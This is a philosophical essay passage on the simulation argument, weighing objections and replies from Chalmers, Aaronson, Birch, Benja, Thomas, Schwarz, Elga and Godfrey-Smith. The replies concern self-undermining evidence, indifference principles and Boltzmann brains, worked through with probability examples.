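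Chalmers answered Aaronson at a conference in Florida in 2024. He joked that having no empirical consequences makes a question bad for science but good for philosophy. Then he asked Aaronson to imagine that we are running a simulation. Our claim that the people inside are in a simulation would clearly mean something, he argued, even if they could never find out. If truth doesn't depend on who is looking, then the claim that we are in a simulation also means something, since it would mean something to whoever was simulating us.

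Aaronson wouldn't go that far. He said that if the question had no empirical consequences, he would concede at most that it was "pre-meaningful", his word for questions he neither accepts as meaningful nor dismisses as meaningless. He would listen to an argument that such a question means something, but expects the answer to depend on one's philosophical views. If the question affected what we should expect to see or how we should live, it would be meaningful to everyone.

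Chalmers has the stronger argument, even against someone who says that a claim has meaning only if somebody, somewhere, could check it. That requirement would make whether the question has meaning depend on its answer, which is absurd. If we are simulated, the simulators can check that we are, but if we aren't, there may be nobody outside our world to check. Aaronson is right, though, that meaning alone doesn't give anybody a reason to spend time on the question.

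Sabine, a commenter on his post, raised a different difficulty. She asked in what sense a simulation is a simulation, and not just another part of reality, if its creators can't interfere with it. Bostrom would agree that it is part of reality, along with the computer and the civilization that built it. It is still a simulation because everything in it depends on that computer and would stop if the computer broke down, even if nobody could change anything inside it.

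That dependence might matter for how we should live, which is one of Aaronson's tests. Thomas quotes Jenkins's 2006 argument that simulators would want to avoid simulations within simulations and would therefore probably end ours around the time we could make our own. Planning for anything after that would be futile. Thomas calls this highly speculative but thinks simulated life could carry distinctive risks. If someone's credence in a concealing simulator is 0.158 and they think 1 per cent of such simulators would end their worlds this century, they face an extra risk of about 1 in 630, even if the simulator hides every sign of itself.

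Again, nobody knows what simulators want. They might be just as likely to rescue us from a disaster as to cause one. Bostrom says that people who wonder what to do if they are simulated should brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to others, much as they should anyway. He believes the hypothesis may have many weak or subtle implications, but no very radical ones at present.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether it makes sense to assign a probability to a hypothesis nobody can test. One compared the simulation hypothesis to a mystical explanation and said that people believe such things mainly because of how they feel. The original poster replied that we can reason about the probability of untestable hypotheses, and that the idea of being simulated had never felt good. The critic asked how anyone could know that such reasoning was faulty without feedback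 from experiments. The original poster suggested looking for opposing arguments, checking each step for fallacies and asking others to do the same. The critic thought these were good ideas but no substitute for testing, and called the hypothesis "not even wrong".

Bostrom and Kulczycki found the mistake in Bostrom's formula by reasoning alone, so its repair supports the other side on one point. But the critic is right about the numbers that go into such formulas. The person in the worked example assigned a credence of 0.15 to a concealing simulator. That person might change it to 0.05 or 0.5 after hearing a good argument about what simulators would want, but never because of further failed searches.

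## Whether the argument undermines the evidence for being simulated

Other numbers in Bostrom's formula do depend on observation. He uses what physicists have learned about matter, energy and the limits of computing to argue that an interested civilization would run an enormous number of ancestor-simulations. Physicists learned this from instruments, and if we are simulated, a simulator could have chosen every reading. So anyone who concludes that we are probably simulated seems to lose one of their reasons for thinking so.

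Philosophers call an argument self-undermining when its conclusion removes the reason for accepting one of its premises. Suppose a man reads in his newspaper that almost every copy on sale today is a forgery full of invented stories. If he believes the report, he should suspect that his own copy is forged, and then he has no good reason to believe the report. But he can hardly go back to trusting the paper as he did before he read it.

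Fabien Besnard raised this objection to Bostrom in 2004. The physicist Max Tegmark later gave a version that Chalmers quotes in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. Tegmark argues that the relevant computing power is that of the universe in which our simulation runs, not that of our own universe, and that we know essentially nothing about the universe in which it runs.

### Three claims that can't all be true

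Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, turned the objection into a choice between three claims:

- Good Evidence: scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computing.
- Impoverished Evidence: our evidence doesn't support any empirical claim that bears on whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have real human hands.
- Parity of Evidence: we are at least as well placed to know about our own bodies as about the limits of computing.

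If we can learn from our evidence what a planet-sized computer could do, and we know at least as much about our hands, then we must be able to learn something about our hands from our evidence. So at least one of the three claims is false.

Bostrom relies on Good Evidence when he argues that mature civilizations could run huge numbers of simulations. He relies on Impoverished Evidence when he compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If carriers were usually tall, a short person who learned that 60 per cent of people carry the DNA should be less than 60 per cent confident that she does. Similarly, if our evidence favours our being flesh and blood, the proportion of sims shouldn't settle how confident we are that we are sims.

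Birch thinks Bostrom would be admitting defeat if he gave up Impoverished Evidence. Bostrom could still say that one of his three alternatives is true, but he couldn't say how confident we should be that we are simulated. For example, he wants to say that anyone with a credence of 0.7 in his first two alternatives should have a credence of about 0.3 or more in being simulated, but someone with good evidence that they have real hands could ignore that figure.

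If Bostrom gave up Good Evidence, he would be left with a weaker conclusion that has four alternatives. Either we are simulated, in which case our evidence about computing may be wrong, or we aren't, and one of the original three is true. But our evidence could also be misleading if we were brains in vats or deceived by an evil demon. Bostrom would have to exclude these possibilities without also excluding simulators, and Birch doesn't see how he could. The argument would also lose what made it new, because it was meant to persuade people who trust science.

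That leaves Parity of Evidence, which someone might deny by saying that the limits of computing are the same whatever a computer is made of, so we can study them even in a simulated world. Birch answers that this is probably false. Bostrom himself points out that computers made of nuclear matter or plasma might be faster than ordinary ones, and base reality might have different laws as well as materials.

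A better defence sets only a lower limit on the computing power of base reality. A simulated computer can't do more computing than the machine that runs it, so if our world contains powerful computers, base reality must contain computers at least as powerful. Birch replies that a simulator can make powerful computers appear to exist without building any, for example by giving one person the experience of reading about them. Nobody has built a computer the size of a planet, but our physical theories imply that one is possible, and a simulator would need to fake only the experiments that support those theories. Birch concludes that all a sim could be confident of about the limits of computing is that somebody managed to run at least one simulation.

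Birch allows one exception, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you learn that a brain in a vat somewhere in your world has exactly the same experiences as you. If the human being with those experiences has good evidence about physics, and the brain has the same evidence, then both have good evidence, though neither can tell which of the two they are. The match must be perfect, because if bananas looked a different colour to the brain, you would no longer know what colour they are. Simulations of human life in general wouldn't match anyone's experiences that closely. Bostrom would not need a perfect match if simulated people usually had accurate evidence about computing, but Birch sees no reason to assume that they would.

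### The reply from two cases

Bostrom answers the objection by arguing that at least one of his three alternatives holds whether or not we are simulated. If we are, base reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and his third alternative is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computing is accurate and the original argument applies, so one of the three alternatives is probably true.

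The third alternative means different things in the two cases. In the first, it means that we are simulated, which follows trivially because that case assumes it. The second case assumes that we aren't simulated, so there the alternative has to mean that almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Bostrom has therefore established Birch's list of four alternatives. That is enough to defend his claim that some alternative is true, but he still has to show that it should affect our credence in being simulated.

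Chalmers tries to show directly that we are probably simulated, whether or not our evidence about computing power is heavily misleading. If it is, he says, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation. If it isn't, the original argument applies and leads to the same conclusion.

Both steps are open to doubt. Physicists might be badly wrong about computing without anyone deceiving them, or neuroscientists might have underestimated what a brain does. Chalmers partly allows for this by counting "sims take too much computer power" among his sim blockers. The other step is doubtful because accurate evidence may itself be a clue to whether we are simulated. If simulators often mislead their sims about physics, learning that our evidence is accurate should make us less confident that we are simulated.

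He also answers Tegmark by arguing that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours. This is true, but it doesn't address Birch's objection, because a simulator could make our world look as if it could support simulations when it couldn't.

### An inequality and an answer to it

Birch argued that the list of four alternatives would help Bostrom only if he added a new principle. Suppose we know that if we aren't simulated, a fraction x of all people are. Under the principle, our credence in being simulated should then be at least x. Birch tested this on a changed version of the DNA example, in which you hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Unless you have a reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to trust the figure. But any such reason is also evidence about whether you carry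 the sequence, so you shouldn't rely on the figure alone.

Benja, a participant in the LessWrong discussion of Birch's paper, showed that the new principle follows from Bostrom's original one. Let A be the claim that a fraction x of all people are simulated. Let B be the claim that the fraction isn't x but that I, in particular, am simulated. The statement "if I'm not simulated, the fraction is x" is true exactly when A or B is true, and they can't both be true. Let p be the probability of A, given that one of them is true. Under A, Bostrom's principle gives me a probability of x of being simulated. Under B, the probability is 1. So the overall probability is:

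xp + (1 − p) ≥ x

The left side exceeds x by (1 − x)(1 − p), which is never negative. If x is 0.9 and p is 0.5, the probability that I am simulated is 0.45 + 0.5, or 0.95. The DNA example works the same way. If the figure you heard is wrong, you must be a carrier, so the risk that it is wrong raises the probability that you carry the sequence.

Birch joined the discussion and conceded that this exposed an error in his paper. But he argued that "A or B" leaves out part of our evidence. If A is true, our evidence about the fraction is also accurate, and accurate evidence is much more probable for people who aren't simulated. Taking that into account could bring the probability under A below x.

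Suppose 90 of 100 people are simulated. The 10 unsimulated people all see evidence that 90 per cent of people are simulated. The simulators show this evidence to only 9 of their sims and give the other 81 a different physics. Of the 19 people who see the accurate evidence, 9 are simulated, or about 47 per cent. If we replace 0.9 with 0.47 as the probability under A and keep p at 0.5, the probability of being simulated is about 0.74, which is lower than 0.9.

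Benja replied that Birch was now rejecting Bostrom's original principle, since its credences are supposed to take account of everything a person already knows. He suggested counting only the people for whom physics looks much as it does to us. In the example, x would then be 0.47 from the start, and the inequality would hold again.

Benja is right about the algebra, and his way of counting is better. It also keeps the important part of Birch's objection, but as a question about numbers. Bostrom needs many sims who see physics like ours, not just many sims. Bostrom has a partial answer, because ancestor-simulations replay the mental history of a civilization, including what its physicists thought they had discovered. If we are unsimulated and our descendants run such simulations, most of the people in them should see our physics. Birch can still reject the principle for a different reason.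 He told the LessWrong participants that he thinks our evidence does support our having real hands, so the dispute returns to whether a person who sees a table has evidence that a sim lacks.

### Assuming that we aren't simulated

Thomas agrees that the usual argument has a problem with evidence. If we are in a simulation, we know little about how many people live in base reality or how many simulations are run there. He therefore uses our evidence about computing only on the assumption that we are not simulated, because in that case it is evidence about base reality. He also replaces the claim that sims outnumber everyone else with the claim that, if we are unsimulated, the expected number of sims for each unsimulated person is high. He counts only people who live on something like twenty-first-century Earth.

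In Thomas's example, we assume that we are unsimulated, and give a 90 per cent chance that there will never be any such sims and a 10 per cent chance that there will be 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of these sims to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. Thomas proves that the odds of being simulated are at least as high as this ratio, provided that a person who knew only that she belonged to this group would think she was equally likely to be any member.

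If being unsimulated in a world with sims gets one unit of credence, being unsimulated in a world without sims gets nine, because it is nine times as probable. The world with sims has 100 of them for each unsimulated person, so being simulated gets 100 units. The odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 10, a probability of about 0.91, even though sims seemed unlikely ever to exist.

The weak point is the 10 per cent figure. Forecasters usually estimate the chance that our descendants will run simulations without considering whether we are simulated ourselves. Once we consider that, we have to change some of our credences, but not necessarily the ones Thomas changes. We could keep a total credence of 0.1 in a world with sims and divide it between being unsimulated and being simulated in a ratio of 1 to 100.

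| Possibility | 10% is the chance of sims if we are unsimulated | 10% is the chance of sims overall |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated, no sims ever | 0.082 | 0.900 |
| Unsimulated, 100 sims each | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Simulated | 0.909 | 0.099 |

Thomas's theorem holds in both columns. In the last column, the chance of sims given that we are unsimulated is only about 0.001, so the expected ratio and the odds of being simulated are both about 0.11.

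Each column has a strange consequence. Under Thomas's assignment, we would be almost certain of being simulated even if sims were extremely unlikely: a one in a million chance of a billion sims per person would give odds of 1,000 to 1. Under the other assignment, someone who learned that she was unsimulated would have to cut the chance that her descendants will run simulations from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, although she had learned nothing about their computers or their plans. Thomas's repair meets Birch's objection, since it does not require a sim to trust evidence about base reality. But whether it shows that we are probably simulated depends on which column we choose, and we cannot settle that by measuring computing power.

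Thomas also needs the rest of our evidence to have little bearing on whether we are simulated. He worries that our universe is over 10 billion years old, vast and mostly lifeless, while most simulated worlds probably aren't, because it would be easier to simulate a small inhabited region and fake the rest. We have strong evidence against being simulated if we know that our universe really is like this, but not if we know only that it looks this way. He tentatively suggests that the high odds he has calculated could prevent us from knowing more than how it looks.

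Birch's charge of selective trust applies best to arguments in which we assume that our scientific picture of the world is true and then try to work out where we are in it. Suppose Anna's picture includes her kitchen, where the thermometer reads 4 °C, and a million simulations run by her descendants, none of which contains exactly the same kitchen. She can immediately place herself among the unsimulated people in this picture. She could be unsure of her place only if she set aside what she knows about her kitchen while still trusting the physics.

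She avoids this if she compares whole possible worlds, each of which contains everything she has observed. In one, her kitchen belongs to the original history, and in others it belongs to one of the simulations. She then has to ask how probable each world was before she observed anything. She doesn't have to trust some of her evidence and ignore the rest, but her answer depends heavily on her starting credences.

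### Giving sceptical scenarios almost no credence

Schwarz (2026), in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, argues that those starting credences should be heavily against a simulation. He compares the simulation hypothesis with two scenarios that nobody takes seriously. In one, the world has been exactly as we have observed it, but everything turns into plum jam tomorrow. In the other, he seems to be typing in a café but is really Napoleon on a battlefield. His evidence doesn't count against either scenario, so if he is right to dismiss them, he must have given them almost no credence before he had any evidence. Schwarz thinks the same goes for any scenario in which our empirical methods fail, including most simulations.

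Schwarz adds that his experiences are too rich and coherent for a typical simulation, since most programs that could generate experiences would generate poor and chaotic ones. To the objection that simulators might want coherent experiences, he questions the assumption that there are simulators, since random movements of matter could have produced the computer. This is a weak reply to Chalmers, who counts only designed simulations, and weaker still for ancestor-simulations, whose makers would try to copy coherent lives. Schwarz's case therefore depends mainly on the starting credences.

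He supports it with a parallel from cosmology. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms when particles come together by chance, complete with false memories. This is extremely improbable at any given moment, but in some theories that cosmologists take seriously, the universe lasts so long that it happens countless times. Far more Boltzmann brains than human beings might then have experiences just like yours. If you are equally likely to be any of the beings with those experiences, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. But if you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of the telescopes and textbooks that led you to believe the cosmology are false.

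Let Physics be what we take ourselves to know about the physical world, and let Boltzmann be the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain. We can calculate the probability that both are true in two ways, as P(Physics) × P(Boltzmann | Physics) or as P(Boltzmann) × P(Physics | Boltzmann). Since P(Boltzmann) can't be more than 1, it follows that:

P(Physics) ≤ P(Physics | Boltzmann) / P(Boltzmann | Physics)

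Suppose that a Boltzmann brain's beliefs about physics have a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that indifference gives you a 90 per cent chance of being such a brain if Physics is true. Then the probability of Physics is at most 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. Schwarz sets the first figure, P(Physics | Boltzmann), at zero, because part of what we know about the physical world is that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star, and a Boltzmann brain doesn't.

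We therefore have to give up either our trust in physics or the rule that we are equally likely to be anyone with our experiences. Schwarz gives up the rule. He thinks sceptical scenarios deserve almost no credence, so he sees no reason to think we are as likely to be deceived observers as undeceived ones, even when both exist in the same world. He says the simulation argument fails for the same reason. Even if most beings with experiences like ours are sims, it doesn't follow that we probably are.

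The bound is much looser for simulations. If we are simulated, somebody has at least one powerful computer, so the claim that base reality allows vast numbers of simulations might then have a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.01. Dividing by 0.9 gives a limit of about 0.56, which is high enough to take the claim seriously. The limit for Boltzmann brains also depends on how much we include in Physics. If Physics meant only that the universe is large enough to produce such brains, a Boltzmann brain would have a good chance of being right about it, and the bound might not rule anything out.

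### When evidence can support its own unreliability

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that it can be reasonable to believe something that casts doubt on your evidence for it. He imagines that you swallow what you think is an aspirin, then read on the bottle's label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on labels. If you took Labelscramble, you can't trust the label, but the label seems to be your only reason for thinking you took it.

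Comparing likelihoods resolves the puzzle. Suppose you had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bottle contained Labelscramble, which would make you see this particular label one time in 10,000. Without the drug, you would have expected to see it one time in 100 million. Multiplying gives 1 in 10 million for taking the drug and seeing the label, and about 1 in 100 million for seeing it without the drug. The odds are therefore 10 to 1 that you took it. You only have to assume that the drug makes such an experience more probable, not that you can read labels.

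The result is different if Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. It would then almost always produce gibberish, so a readable label would be strong evidence that you hadn't taken it. Elga thinks this version may be closer to the case of Boltzmann brains. Human experiences are fairly orderly, while a random brain could have almost any jumble of sensations, so coherent evidence is much less probable for a Boltzmann brain than for a human. He shows that if indifference is correct, our evidence may even favour a small universe without such brains, even though it seems to show a large one.

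Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, use the same difference in likelihood to reach a conclusion closer to Schwarz's. They reject indifference, but would accept a universe full of Boltzmann brains if the evidence supported one. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 100 that she is a Boltzmann brain would reach even odds only if her evidence were 100 times more probable for a Boltzmann brain than for a human being. Coherent experience is more probable for a human being, so it lowers her odds of being a Boltzmann brain.

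They also explain why the sceptical conclusion is tempting even though it doesn't follow. The evidence supports a universe with many Boltzmann brains, and such a universe makes it more probable that you are one. This doesn't show that the evidence makes it more probable that you are one, because evidence for a claim doesn't always support what that claim makes more probable. For example, learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more probable that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more probable that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it can't have landed on 3 or 4.

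The case for being simulated could have the same gap. Evidence that computing is easy makes it more probable that there are many sims, and this may make it more probable that we are among them. But whether the evidence itself makes it more probable that we are sims depends on how often sims see such evidence. They would see it often if simulators usually copy the physics of their own world. If simulators usually give their sims a physics in which computing looks hard, then finding that it looks easy would count against being simulated.

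The simulation argument may not undermine itself, but its defenders can't simply assume that evidence about computing describes base reality. Elga's method requires an estimate of what simulators would show us, and nobody has good evidence about that. Bostrom doesn't need this estimate for the case in which we are unsimulated, but he does need it to use the same evidence to compare that case with the one in which we are simulated.

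### What simulation realism saves

Schwarz concedes that simulation realism, Chalmers's view that simulated trees are real trees, could answer his objection to the argument. He isn't convinced by this view, but he isn't sure it is false. If it is true, our methods may be reliable for finding out what exists around us, even in a simulation. They would fail only for negative conclusions, such as that there is no further layer of reality. In that case, an argument that used only positive findings about computers and brains wouldn't undermine itself.

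Schwarz goes further on Chalmers's behalf by supposing that our empirical methods include a limited rule of indifference between simulated and unsimulated people with the same experiences. Those methods would then lead us to conclude from positive findings about computers that there probably is another layer of reality, so they wouldn't fail even for negative conclusions. Schwarz accepts that someone could coherently believe the simulation hypothesis on this basis. He still finds it implausible, writing that "layers of reality should not be multiplied without necessity" and comparing the outer layer to a café full of angels that never interact with ordinary matter.

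Realism may protect fewer of our beliefs than Schwarz allows. It can make our beliefs about simulated trees and silicon chips true, but the claim that a planet-sized computer could run millions of ancestor-simulations is about something nobody has built. In a shortcut simulation, the program might have no way to make such a computer work. Our prediction about it would then be false, even though the chips on our desks would be real digital chips.

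Schwarz says that "of course" his argument begs the question against someone who believes we are simulated, and adds that we shouldn't try to meet a sceptic on the sceptic's own ground. That is a reasonable response to someone who offers only the bare possibility of a simulation, since we could never learn anything if we had to refute every such possibility. It is less satisfactory against Bostrom, who starts from our ordinary beliefs rather than from doubt.

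Schwarz has to stay confident that he isn't simulated even if sims are common. Suppose there were a million sims for every unsimulated person with your experiences. To remain 99 per cent sure that you weren't simulated, you would have to treat being any particular sim as about 100 million times less probable than being the unsimulated person. Chalmers imagines a visitor to a country where most zebras are holograms, and it would be unreasonable for her to think this way about a zebra she sees. Schwarz could reply that she learned about the holograms by methods that work even if the zebra she sees is a hologram, whereas a sim may have no methods that work. This reply is good if simulations are as deceptive as he thinks, but much weaker if sims can learn nearly everything about their surroundings, as Chalmers believes.

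### If reasoning itself may be edited

All these arguments require a person to remember the premises while working towards the conclusion. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that people who doubt the external world usually stop too soon. If they suspend belief in the room around them, they should also suspend belief in the past, including the last few seconds. That would leave them with about half a second of impressions and some trains of thought already under way. For example, a person adding a column of figures couldn't be sure she had remembered to carry the 2.

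Godfrey-Smith mentions an argument by the philosopher Susanna Rinard that doubt about the external world leads to doubt about complex reasoning. She uses it against the sceptic, but he doesn't think we can reason our way out of scepticism like this. He thinks the project of rebuilding our beliefs from what is undeniable at this moment fails.

For the same reason, Godfrey-Smith rejects a popular way of dismissing Boltzmann brains, which Chalmers takes from the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll points out that if you are a Boltzmann brain, you have no good evidence for the physics that predicts such brains. Without that physics, the idea is extremely improbable, so you can go back to believing that you are an ordinary person. Godfrey-Smith objects to the last step because, if the physics is right, countless Boltzmann brains are reasoning the same way and reaching a false conclusion. He adds that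 if Carroll's reply worked, it would work equally well against the simulation argument, because simulators might have invented all our memories and background knowledge, including whatever we rely on to guess what simulators want.

Godfrey-Smith isn't worried about being simulated. He thinks our ordinary picture of the world gives us little reason to expect large numbers of sims, and that someone who abandons that picture has no basis for estimating their number. This makes Bostrom's argument hard to sustain, since he must trust the picture enough to estimate how many sims there are, and keep trusting it after concluding that he may be one of them.

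A simulator that edited reasoning would rule out even that approach. It could make a faulty step in Birch's paper or Schwarz's look sound, just as it could make the astronomer sure that 17 × 24 is 418. Comparing likelihoods, as Elga does, wouldn't help, because the person would have to use the same edited mind to compare them.

If this possibility is a reason to distrust all reasoning, it is also a reason to distrust the argument that led to it. A person who accepts that argument therefore loses her grounds for accepting it, like the man with the newspaper. Her reasoning could still be unsound, since she could have the same thoughts if somebody were editing them. But she is left with no way to work out how probable the editing is, or to use that possibility as evidence for or against being simulated.

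People sometimes discover that their reasoning has failed. A dreamer who is sure she has proved a theorem may wake up and see that the proof was nonsense, because her reasoning works again when she is awake. Someone whose simulator had edited her thinking all her life would never have a period of working reasoning in which to notice the errors, and she could not find out by argument whether she was in that position.
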